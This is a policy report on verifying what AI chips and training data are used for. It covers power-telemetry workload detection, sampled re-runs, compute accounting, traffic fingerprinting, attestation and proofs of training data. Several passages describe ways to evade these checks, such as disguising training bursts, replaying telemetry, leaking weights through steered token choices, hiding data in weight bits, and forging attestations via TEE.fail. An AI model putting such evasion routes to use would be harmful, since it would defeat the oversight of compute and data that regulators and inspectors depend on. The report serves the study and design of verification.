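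Congress has considered making such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law and make exporters report signs of diversion. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over rented computing. The House passed it in January 2026, but at the end of November Nvidia was still calling on Congress to write the remote access rules into law. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

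Nvidia resisted tighter controls for years, and tracking has a commercial cost. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, after American politicians called for location tracking. Even a buyer with nothing to hide may dislike a chip that reports to a foreign company. A design that reveals only the chip's identity and its distance from a server would be easier to accept than one that also sends data about what the chip is doing.

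Even a perfect location check can't replace end use by itself, since a customer abroad can rent chips that never leave their declared site.

### Why fixed thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the 9.5 × 10^24 operations that fit under BIS's limit would achieve a year from now what takes 5.7 × 10^25 today.

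To hold capabilities constant, BIS would have to cut the limit from 12 million TPP to 2 million after one year and to about 333,000 after two. The last figure equals 21 H100s, which fit in three ordinary servers. A rule that strict would cover many harmless businesses, and officials could hardly examine them all. But the sixfold yearly estimate is an average, and some improvements may help large training runs more than small ones.

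Better hardware, by contrast, makes a fixed threshold stricter over time. As chips get faster, fewer are needed to reach 12 million TPP, so ordinary customers start to exceed a limit that BIS meant for large ones. The same threshold can therefore become too strict for harmless customers while becoming too loose for dangerous models.

Thresholds for training computation have the same weakness. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have controlled the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the bureau never enforced it, and the November rule formally removed it. California still uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its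 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations. California's definition would not cover those models, however capable they are.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Anthropic's models had usually been too high. This quantity is in principle an exact number, but because outsiders have misjudged it, an authority that relies on a computing-power threshold needs either the developer's records or honest reporting by the developer.

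Legislators can leave room for adjustment. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold and designate models below it that are capable enough. Designating a model takes longer, because somebody first has to notice and test it, but it doesn't depend on how the developer achieved the model's capabilities.

Limits on chips can still be useful despite algorithmic progress. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company with ten times as many chips can use the same improved methods on a larger scale and run more experiments to find further improvements. A limit of 12 million TPP is therefore easier to defend as a way to keep Chinese companies behind their American competitors than as a way to prevent them from developing any particular capability.

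## Can an outsider verify what AI chips are being used for?

An outsider can often tell whether AI chips are training a model or running one, and can sometimes check that they are doing the job their operator declared. But measuring the chips does not show what the results will be used for.

Suppose a data centre's operator tells an inspector that its chips run a customer-service chatbot. The inspector may want to know whether the chips are doing inference, as a chatbot requires, or training. A stricter inspector would ask whether they run this chatbot and nothing else. Even with both answers, an inspector would not know what people do with the chatbot's replies. A chip does the same kinds of calculation and uses about the same power whether it is generating a football report or a plan for a cyberattack. An inspector could tell these apart by reading the text, but that would intrude on customers'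 privacy. Even the text can be ambiguous, since a request to find weak points in a company's network might come from its own security staff or from a criminal.

### Recognising training from outside

Training, unlike inference, also requires a chip to work backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much computation as running the input forward. The chip then updates the weights, which mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so it briefly draws less power. To classify workloads, researchers record many known jobs, fit software to the patterns, and test it on jobs that were not used to fit it.

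In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. The readings contain no weights, data or code, so this method exposes few secrets.

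They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the software to catch them. In the last round, the attacker had a copy of the software. One trick was to run the copy alongside the training and switch to another job whenever the copy gave a probability above 30% that the chips were being used for training. Such tricks evaded the existing version up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the software caught every trick it had been trained on, but only 43% to 87% of attempts that used a new trick of this kind.

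All these figures depend on the readings being genuine. An operator controls the software that reports them and could replay old readings from inference while training a model. To prevent this, chips would need tamper-resistant sensors and a secure way to sign the readings.

An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) describes clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, the researchers distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were new to the software.

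They also tried four disguises. The software caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even though it had not seen the disguise being tested. The fourth hid short bursts of low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model, among long stretches of inference. The software caught this between 48% and 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time once the researchers added a rule to detect the power dip. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a successful one would be expensive.

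A single power meter for the whole building might detect a large training run without a probe on every chip, because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that reads the building's power at least twice a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work between pauses, hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method detected 87% of the disguised runs. In a small real experiment, the disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train the model.

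Nobody has tested this on a real data centre. The simulation also left out large batteries, which an operator could use to smooth the building's power, perhaps legitimately, to protect the grid. An inspector would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. Some legitimate work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, might also have a regular rhythm and cause false alarms.

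Power readings sampled slowly reveal little about the workload, but faster sampling can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, so an operator has good reason to care who holds the recordings.

### Comparing the chips with the declared job

An inspector who knows what the operator declared can look for anything that differs from it, without having to anticipate every way of disguising other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 in November 2026. He gave the software recordings of only the declared work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle). It then detected all 188 periods of training hidden between stretches of inference, typically three seconds after the training began.

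The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and the model was tiny, with 168 million weights. Still, the rate would have to fall a great deal before inspectors could follow up each alarm.

An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, because the software also reacted to ordinary non-AI calculations and its score could not distinguish them from training. The method could suit a rule like the US exception for commercial recommender systems. An operator would record its recommender jobs, and an inspector would ask about anything else. But Kimpson's declared work was a language model, so somebody would first have to test the method on recommenders.

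The weak point is the recording of declared work, because the operator runs the chips while the inspector records them. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the software missed all of the best-disguised training. It still caught ordinary training, so testing it only on that would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and test the alarm on the best-disguised training a cheat could produce. They would also need recordings from several days, because an alarm set from a single session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

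### Re-running a random sample

A more direct check is to repeat part of the declared job and see whether the result matches. *SciCheck* (2026), a November 2026 design for checking scientific training runs, works roughly as follows:

1. The operator divides the training run into segments. For each one, it saves the weights at the start and end and notes which data it used.
2. It computes a hash of these records, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them, and publishes it.
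3. A random number that did not exist before then selects the segments to check.
4. The checker loads the starting weights, repeats the calculations on the same data, and compares the final weights with the saved ones.

The order matters. If the operator knew the selection in advance, it could prepare those segments honestly and invent the rest.

If a fraction f of the records is false and the checker tests n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 95% chance requires about 3/f checks. In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that falsified 0.1% of its records. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so sampling suits very large sites.

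A small fraction of false records can still hide a lot of computing. If every record covers the same amount, 0.1% of the records at a 100,000-chip site cover the work of 100 chips. The formula also assumes that a checker always recognises a false record. If the checker recognised only half of them, the chance of detection in the example would fall from 96% to 80%.

It is difficult to tell whether a repeated calculation matches the declared one, because AI calculations do not always repeat exactly. Chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *SciCheck* therefore allows some error. It measures how far the result of a repeated segment of training is from the declared result, relative to how far the weights moved. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference can already be repeated exactly, to the last bit, if the hardware, software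 and grouping of requests are the same. DeepSeek published software for this in 2026, apparently with little loss of speed.

Researchers have built and measured parts of this approach. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a system that records intermediate results while fine-tuning a model and later repeats a sample of the work in secure hardware. Recording slowed training by 11% to 36%. For a model with 14 billion weights, the system stored 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would take roughly 90 to 150 terabytes. *SciCheck* saves space by choosing its sample after each pass through the data, which lets the operator delete everything else.

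Re-running a job exposes more than a power meter does, because the checker needs the weights, the data and the training code. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a way to confirm that each step matches a method the operator fixed in advance, without showing the method to the checker. Rival governments might instead re-run the job in a data centre they both trust, though Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

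Random sampling tests the records an operator hands over. It cannot find a job the operator left out.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

An inspector can look for undeclared jobs by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. It is similar to taking stock of nuclear material, but in chip-hours instead of kilograms.

A site with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can prove how it used 6.5 million of them, 700,000 remain unexplained. Some of these will be idle time and repairs. But over four such months, the unexplained time adds up to 2.8 million chip-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek reported for training DeepSeek-V3. The inspector therefore has to confirm that the chips were idle or under repair, or that the gap is too small to matter.

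*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that electricity bills are a poor way to verify what AI chips are being used for. Every calculation uses energy, but the amount varies widely. On Nvidia's A100, the operations tested used from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule each. Most of this difference came from the length of the numbers, but their values mattered too. Even when the inspector knew the length, the energy per operation could vary by a factor of two.

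An operator can exploit this by running the declared job on numbers that use little energy, such as zeros, and using the saved energy for a hidden job, so that total energy use looks normal. In the researchers' tests, this method hid work equal to 41% of the chip's full declared capacity. Their worst-case estimate was 116%, which is above 100% because hidden work can use shorter numbers that the chip processes faster.

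Inspectors could narrow the gap by repeating the declared job on their own chips and measuring its energy. This would lower the worst case to 34%, but only if they also knew how fast the operator's chips were running. No method for establishing that speed is ready for use, and without it the worst case stays near 100%. If inspectors can also assume that the hidden job resembles a real language model rather than multiplication by zero, the worst case drops to 7.1%. A further assumption about the power a chip uses when it is not calculating lowers it to 5.9%. If 5.9% held for a whole site of 10,000 chips, the operator could still hide the work of 590 chips.

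### Recording what enters and leaves

A hidden computing job is of little use to its owner if the results cannot leave the data centre. In a June 2026 paper, Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that fingerprints all traffic between a data centre and the outside world.

The device first overwrites the parts of each data packet where an operator could hide a message, such as spare fields in the routing information. It uses random numbers that the operator and inspector generate together so that neither can control them. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, since their timing could also carry a message. Finally, it hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector.

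The operator keeps the original data. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the operator must deliver the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared jobs and checks that they produce the same traffic. The inspector never sees the contents directly. The design uses optical splitters, passive parts that copy the light in a fibre, to avoid relying on a processor that both sides trust. Each side can watch what the other's equipment sends without interfering with it.

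The paper presents a design and a set of estimates, but no hardware demonstration yet. The authors' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built devices that clean traffic at that higher speed. The authors expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

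The largest remaining leak is the AI's own output. Language models produce text in tokens, or word fragments, and often choose among several plausible ones. Because a re-run has to tolerate small differences, an operator could steer some of those choices to encode a message. The authors estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would mostly prevent this leak. Faking hardware failures to send a message would leak only about a thousand bits a day.

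The device does not stop a hidden job from running inside the building, and a secret cable or radio link would defeat it. A short result could also be valuable. For example, an operator that spent a month searching for a password would need to leak only a few characters.

### Making some uses impractical

Inspectors would have less to detect if the chips could not do the forbidden work efficiently. Training a large model means exchanging huge amounts of data between chips, while a chatbot sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

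Suppose each group of chips has one outside link that carries a gigabit per second. If every chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, and each token takes up 200 bytes with its packaging, the group sends about 0.4 gigabits per second, which the link can carry. But if several groups try to train a model with 70 billion weights together, each group may need to share a two-byte correction for every weight after each step, or 140 gigabytes. Sending this would take about 19 minutes, whereas a normal training step takes about a second.

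The operator could respond by exchanging corrections less often. With one exchange every 500 steps, the group would calculate for about eight minutes and then wait 19 minutes. This is slow but possible, and compressing the corrections would shorten the wait. A modest limit would achieve even less, since DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s despite their slower links.

A group can also train smaller models by itself. In a year, 128 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of what the November limit on rented chips allows. Slow links also don't restrict harmful inference.

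Still, Scher and Thiergart think the approach needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus inspectors who can check the cables. It does not require access to anyone's code, and inspecting cables is easier than checking what the chips compute. The approach remains a proposal, and it would work much better for a data centre that promises to do only inference than for one that also trains models.

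### Six layers, three of them human

Each of these methods has gaps, so an agreement would need to combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to set out how governments might do this. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared jobs ran as described, that those jobs obeyed the rules, that declared sites ran nothing else, and that no undeclared sites existed. A government that wants to cheat will target whichever of these checks is easiest to fool.

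The authors describe six layers of verification. The last column of the table adds whether each could help with the question of purpose.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Could it reveal what the work is for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved system software and keep signed records | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing | Only if someone examines the content |
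| Network taps | Devices record traffic between chips and compare it with declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Only if someone examines the content |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and re-runs show whether declared work adds up | Inspectors need secure computers of their own | No, apart from what a re-run exposes |
| Whistleblowers | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Yes |
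| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Some people lie well | Yes |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Yes |

If three layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch it about 94% of the time. But layers can share a weakness. For example, three kinds of sensor at declared sites would all miss an undeclared site.

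The technical layers are also the least ready, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. Some AI chips already have confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined for private safety tests. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined governments could get around the technical layers until researchers make much more progress.

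People involved in a project can also reveal its purpose, which sensors cannot detect. An engineer may know that a "research" model is meant for next year's product, or that a customer wants an inference service for hacking. Emails and insiders exposed several of the false purposes in earlier cases, including the misuse of children's genetic data and Cambridge Analytica's failure to delete Facebook data. This evidence is most likely to exist when a project involves many people. If only two people are running a finished model on a few servers, there may be no one else to interview.

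Human sources create risks of their own. An interview can expose trade secrets that a power meter would not, and a government could abuse a reporting programme to watch its critics. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend limiting whistleblowing to specific violations and keeping the reports out of public view.

### Hidden and scattered chips

Sensors are useless at a site that inspectors don't know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips and data centres can be disguised. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to see whether any leave. These inspections require the host government's permission and would miss chips that have already been smuggled.

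An operator can also spread a job across many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, so an agreement might have to include monitoring of fairly small data centres. If a customer splits a training run between cloud companies, workload classification could help each company recognise its part. To discover that the parts belonged together, the companies would have to compare records and so share information about their customers.

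Most proposals don't cover the smallest users. Baker and colleagues cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly because a lower threshold would intrude on ordinary computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors.

This exclusion is reasonable for the largest training runs, but running a finished model takes far less equipment. One server with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek-V3, whose weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes. Baker and colleagues think that chip features and network taps might control use on this scale if every copy of a model stayed encrypted on monitored chips. But DeepSeek-V3's weights are already public, so anyone with a suitable server can run it without appearing in an inspector's records.

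## What can replace declared purposes in rules on data?

Rules on data can depend on where people analyse the data, which programs can read it, and what a developer can prove about how it trained a model. Unlike rules on chips, they can't depend on a count, because a student can copy a hospital's brain scans to a laptop without any going missing from the hospital. Deletion is just as hard to check, because someone who deletes one copy in front of an inspector may have kept another.

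### Keeping the data in one place

A data holder can avoid the problem by never handing over a copy of the data. In a secure research environment, analysts log in to a system that holds the data, work there and take away only their results. According to Progress Educational Trust (2026), British environments follow the "Five Safes" (safe people, projects, settings, data and outputs), a framework that the Office for National Statistics developed and that the government's new genomic data guidance also uses. Approving a project still means judging its declared purpose, but the data holder can check most of the rest directly.

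UK Biobank, the health database whose records appeared for sale in April 2026, fell short on the last of the five. From 2012, approved researchers downloaded de-identified data to their own computers and signed an agreement to delete it when they finished. In 2024 UK Biobank made an online platform the default and prohibited researchers from exporting participants' records. They could still download their results, and nobody checked those files. In March 2026 the campaign group medConfidential, in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), pointed out the apparent lack of output checking.

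An anonymous researcher alerted UK Biobank to the sale a few weeks later. UK Biobank's oversight committee (2026) investigated three listings on a Chinese marketplace. In one case, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export data. In another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, though the committee relied heavily on what the researchers' institutions told it.

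Taking records off the platform broke the agreement whatever the reason, so UK Biobank could ban the institutions once it had traced the data to their projects. It did not have to prove what any of these people intended.

The fix has burdened honest researchers. UK Biobank closed the platform in April and planned to reopen it in stages from September. In the announcement, *UKB-RAP*, chief executive Collins (2026) extended every project by six months and warned that researchers would at first be unable to download any results, and that staff could then check only a limited number by hand. An automated check is due in early 2027. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that, in late October, the platform had passed an outside security review but was still waiting for official approval.

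The platform also does nothing about the copies that researchers downloaded earlier. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that some researchers had accidentally posted participants' data online, including hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. The committee wants UK Biobank to get confirmation that researchers have deleted old copies and to audit some of them. An audit may find a forgotten file, but it can't prove that no other copy exists.

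Checking outputs is harder when the output is an AI model. A checker can see that a table of averages contains no individual records, but can't tell what information a model's weights contain. Suppose a researcher wants to smuggle out 200 one-byte facts about each of 500,000 people, a total of 100 megabytes. The researcher could store 125 megabytes in a model with a billion weights by changing only the last bit of each weight, which would barely affect how well the model works. A cautious data holder might therefore keep the trained model inside the environment as well.

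Some misuse doesn't require exporting the data. The race researchers who misused American children's data wrote that they wanted to confirm their beliefs privately, which they could have done by reading a result on a screen. A secure environment can log every analysis, so a reviewer could at least compare the log with the approved project.

### Releasing data only to an approved program

Confidential computing lets a data holder approve a particular program instead of trusting the person who runs it. Suppose a hospital will let a university use its scans only to train a tumour detector. The hospital encrypts the scans and keeps the key. Its experts read the university's training program and record the program's hash.

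When the university starts the program, a protected processor hashes the code it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key built into the chip. This step is called attestation. If the hash and signature are correct, the hospital sends the decryption key to memory that the server's owner can't read. If the university has added a line of code that saves the scans, the hash is different and the hospital doesn't send the key.

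The university can't lie about its program, and it can't reuse the scans for another project without new approval. But the hospital's experts have to understand the code well enough to notice a hidden leak. The university could also sell the finished detector to an insurer. To prevent this, the hospital would have to keep the detector's weights encrypted too and release them only to an approved program.

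The hospital also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes this as the main drawback of an otherwise fast method. In October 2025, American researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to intercept the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. In some cases they extracted the keys that sign attestations, which would let a dishonest operator forge the attestations the hospital checks. The attack requires physical access to the server, so the hospital would be safer if a third party, rather than the university, housed the server.

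### Proving what a model learned from

If a developer already has the data, a rule can require it to prove what it trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call such a proof "Proof-of-Training-Data". The developer gives an auditor its data in the order it was used, its code, and the weights it saved at regular intervals during training. Re-running all the training would take too much compute, so they looked for a test that needs little compute and that an auditor could apply to every stage.

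Their test works because a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. Suppose its average error on unseen articles is 3.0. If its error on one article drops from 3.0 to 2.7 between two saved versions and then drifts back up, it probably trained on that article between them. If most of the articles the developer lists for that stage show no such drop, the list is probably false.

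The checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, but they are not provably secure. They will almost certainly miss a false list that differs from the true one by only a few items, which would be a serious weakness for a regulator looking for one patient's file. They can also miss data left off the list, because the listed articles may show the expected drop even if the developer also trained on a stolen database.

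*Training Witnesses* tries to catch undeclared training data by recording every update to the weights. It then repeats a random sample of these updates, 1% in the experiments, much as *SciCheck* repeats random segments of a training run. If undeclared data changed the weights, the repeated update gives a different result from the recorded one. At the 1% rate, a developer that hid extra data in one update would have a 99% chance of avoiding the sample, but one that did so in 300 updates would have only about a 5% chance. The system made training at most 19% slower on models with up to 2 billion weights. But the program that signs the records runs on the developer's own machines, and the design assumes that the developer can't tamper with it.

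A zero-knowledge proof can replace that assumption with a mathematical check. The developer publishes commitments, which are fingerprints that fix the data and weights without revealing them. The developer expresses the training as a very long list of equations and produces a short proof that the hidden numbers satisfy them all. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data.

One version, ZkAudit, lets an auditor ask questions after training, including ones nobody had thought of beforehand. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how the developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that the training produced those weights. An auditor can then request a calculation on the hidden data. For example, a regulator could ask whether the dataset included any file from a list of research-only scans.

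The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate the proofs. For low-rank adaptation, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step and less than a fifth of a second to check the final proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites two to four minutes per step for another system, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At these speeds, proving a 10,000-step job would take between two days and four weeks.

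Training a whole language model takes far more work than this, and Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every step with current techniques. They instead prove how well the finished model does on texts that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. Their prototype took 131 seconds to prove the main calculations for a model with 13 billion weights. This takes much less computation than proving the training, but it doesn't establish which data the developer used.

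Proving that a developer used nothing else is harder still. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, gives the example of a developer that trains first on its own scraped data and then on the trust's data. The developer could hide the first stage and still hand over only genuine records. An auditor could prevent this by making training start from random weights that the developer can't choose.

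A developer could still train one model on forbidden data, have it write new documents, and train a second model on those. The developer could then give a valid proof that the second model had learned only from the new documents, so the auditor would also need a proof for the first model and for any model that had helped write the first model's data.

### Searching a finished model for traces

A data owner can look for signs of misuse without the developer's cooperation. Suppose a newspaper writes 1,000 nonsense sentences, picks one at random and hides it on its website. It later measures how well a new language model predicts each sentence. If the model wasn't trained on the published sentence, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that it predicts that sentence best, because the newspaper chose it at random.

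This kind of marker would be good evidence, but models rarely memorize a sentence that appears only once in their training data. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues hid markers in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They could not detect medium-length markers that appeared 100 times. With longer markers that appeared 1,000 times, they could distinguish a marker that was in the training data from one that was not about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Developers often remove repeated text before training, which could remove many of these markers.

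Membership inference is a statistical test of whether an item was in the training set. It usually checks whether the model predicts the text unexpectedly well, so the owner doesn't need to have planted anything in it. According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), such tests work much better on fine-tuned models than on pre-trained ones. Hayes and colleagues (2025) also found limited success on pre-trained models, using a strong version of the test that trains many comparison models. Given one text from the training set and one from outside it, the test picked the right one less than 70% of the time under realistic conditions.

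Weak tests are misleading when most items were not in the training set. Suppose a test flags 30% of the articles a developer used and 5% of those it didn't, and the developer used 1,000 of a newspaper's 10,000 articles. The test would correctly flag 300 and wrongly flag 450, so the developer would have used only 40% of the flagged articles.

The newspaper could do better by testing its whole archive at once. If the developer had used none of it, the test should flag about 500 articles, and 750 would be far too many to be chance. But this only works if the 5% error rate holds for that newspaper's articles. To measure the rate, the newspaper needs articles that the model was not trained on, and the obvious choice is those published after training ended. Those cover different events and people, so they may be harder for the model to predict for that reason alone.

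*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) argues that the tests mostly detect such differences in wording and subject, and that a developer can defeat them by paraphrasing texts before training. A court should therefore be reluctant to rely on such a test without other evidence. The tests may be more useful for deciding which developer's records to demand.

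### Public summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose some of this information themselves, by publishing a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains.

Providers have to follow an official template. For each type of data, such as text or images, they give a size range, the date collection ended and the kinds of source they used, according to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*. They must also name their crawlers and the websites that supplied the most content. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the summary has to cover every stage of training, but that providers need only describe some datasets "in a general manner". These include many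 private datasets.

Companies were slow to start publishing summaries. In December 2025, the advocacy group Open Future wrote in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that it had seen no meaningful summary for the latest models from OpenAI, Google or Mistral. A year later, AIAL's tracker *GPAI Training Transparency*, run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one.

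Most of those summaries are vague. The tracker gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. The Swiss public model Apertus gets an A and an A+, so a provider can write an informative summary with the template.

AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version of the archive they had used. A publisher could search a single version for its own articles, but "Common Crawl" alone covers many years of different pages.

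Outsiders can see when a summary is incomplete, but they can rarely tell whether it is true. One of the template's size ranges for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a provider that counted 5 trillion tokens could leave out another 100 billion without changing its answer. The AI Office can demand internal documents and, according to the tracker, is investigating compliance. Summaries may also help after a leak or a lawsuit, because the evidence that emerges could show that a provider's public statement was false.

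Even a complete summary would not show why someone first collected the data. But if it named the datasets, a rightsholder might recognise that a commercial model was trained on a research-only collection.

### Deleting the model

If an authority can prove misuse, it can make a company delete what it built with the data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from Facebook data. It later took similar action against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever. Everalbum had led users to believe that it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most of them. The company also used faces from their photos to develop recognition software for business customers. In January 2021 it agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, but it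 paid no fine.

The FTC has used the same remedy in other cases. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 Amazon's camera company Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had unlawfully reviewed.

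Deletion can deter misuse better than a small fine because the loss grows with the company's investment. Suppose a company saves €1 million by using research-only data in a model that costs €10 million to train. If the authority orders deletion, the company loses both the saving and the model. By the formula g/(g + F), cheating then pays only if the chance of detection is below about 9%. A company with too little cash to pay a €10 million fine can still delete its model.

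The order may come too late to matter. NBC News revealed in May 2019, 20 months before the settlement, that Everalbum had used customers' photos for training. By the time of the settlement, the company had changed its name to Paravision, and it said its latest face recognition model, released in September 2020, used none of those photos. The FTC could not take back any customers or knowledge the company had gained from the older models.

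A model's weights are also data, so an authority can't easily confirm that a company has deleted every copy. Cambridge Analytica, for example, falsely certified that it had deleted data. If the company has published the weights, deleting its own copy achieves little. If one misused dataset makes up a tiny part of a very large language model's training data, destroying the whole model may be disproportionate. The authority could instead order the company to remove that dataset's influence, but might have to rely on membership inference to check the result.

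None of these substitutes can define what counts as scientific research. Some let a data holder avoid the question, because "no record leaves the platform" and "only this program gets the key" are clear rules for both universities and companies. The table shows how each substitute deals with the three ways a declared purpose can fail.

| Substitute | Lie about the purpose | Later change of use | Vague category |
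|---|---|---|---|
| Secure research environment | A liar can see the data but, with output checks, can't take the records away | The data holder can end access | Export rules avoid it, but project approval doesn't |
| Attested program | Only the approved code gets the data | A new program needs new approval, but a released model can change use | The holder approves code instead of a label |
| Proof of training data | Exposes undeclared data if the records go back to the start | Each new training run needs a new proof | No help |
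| Marker texts and membership inference | May reveal forbidden training, with many errors | The same, even years later | No help |
| Public summary | Gives investigators a statement to test | Providers must update it for new training data | No help |
| Model deletion order | Removes much of the gain once someone proves the lie | The same, if the new use was unlawful | Little help, since the authority must first prove a breach |

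## How can an exemption be written so that less rests on trust?

An exemption requires less trust if it depends on events that leave records, such as a sale or the first use by an outsider. Legislators can write such conditions in several ways, but each burdens some honest people.

### The drafting devices

Legislators could make the exemption depend on conduct, so that it lasts only while nobody outside the laboratory uses the model and nobody sells it. Regulators could confirm both from access logs and payments. This condition would be awkward for researchers with outside partners, such as a hospital team that wants a second hospital to try its model. Legislators could also require researchers to publish their results, but a laboratory with a model that designs viruses would then have to release dangerous details to keep its exemption. It would be safer to let such a laboratory deposit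 its results with an authority.

An exemption can apply only to organisations with a certain status, such as accredited universities or organisations that no company controls. An authority can look up accreditation in minutes, but investigating who controls an organisation takes longer. This condition excludes independent researchers and new organisations, and an accredited university can still claim the exemption for work that is not research.

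A quantity cap limits how much someone can gain by lying about their purpose. It also shuts out very large scientific projects, and a cap on computing power becomes too loose as developers learn to train better models with less of it.

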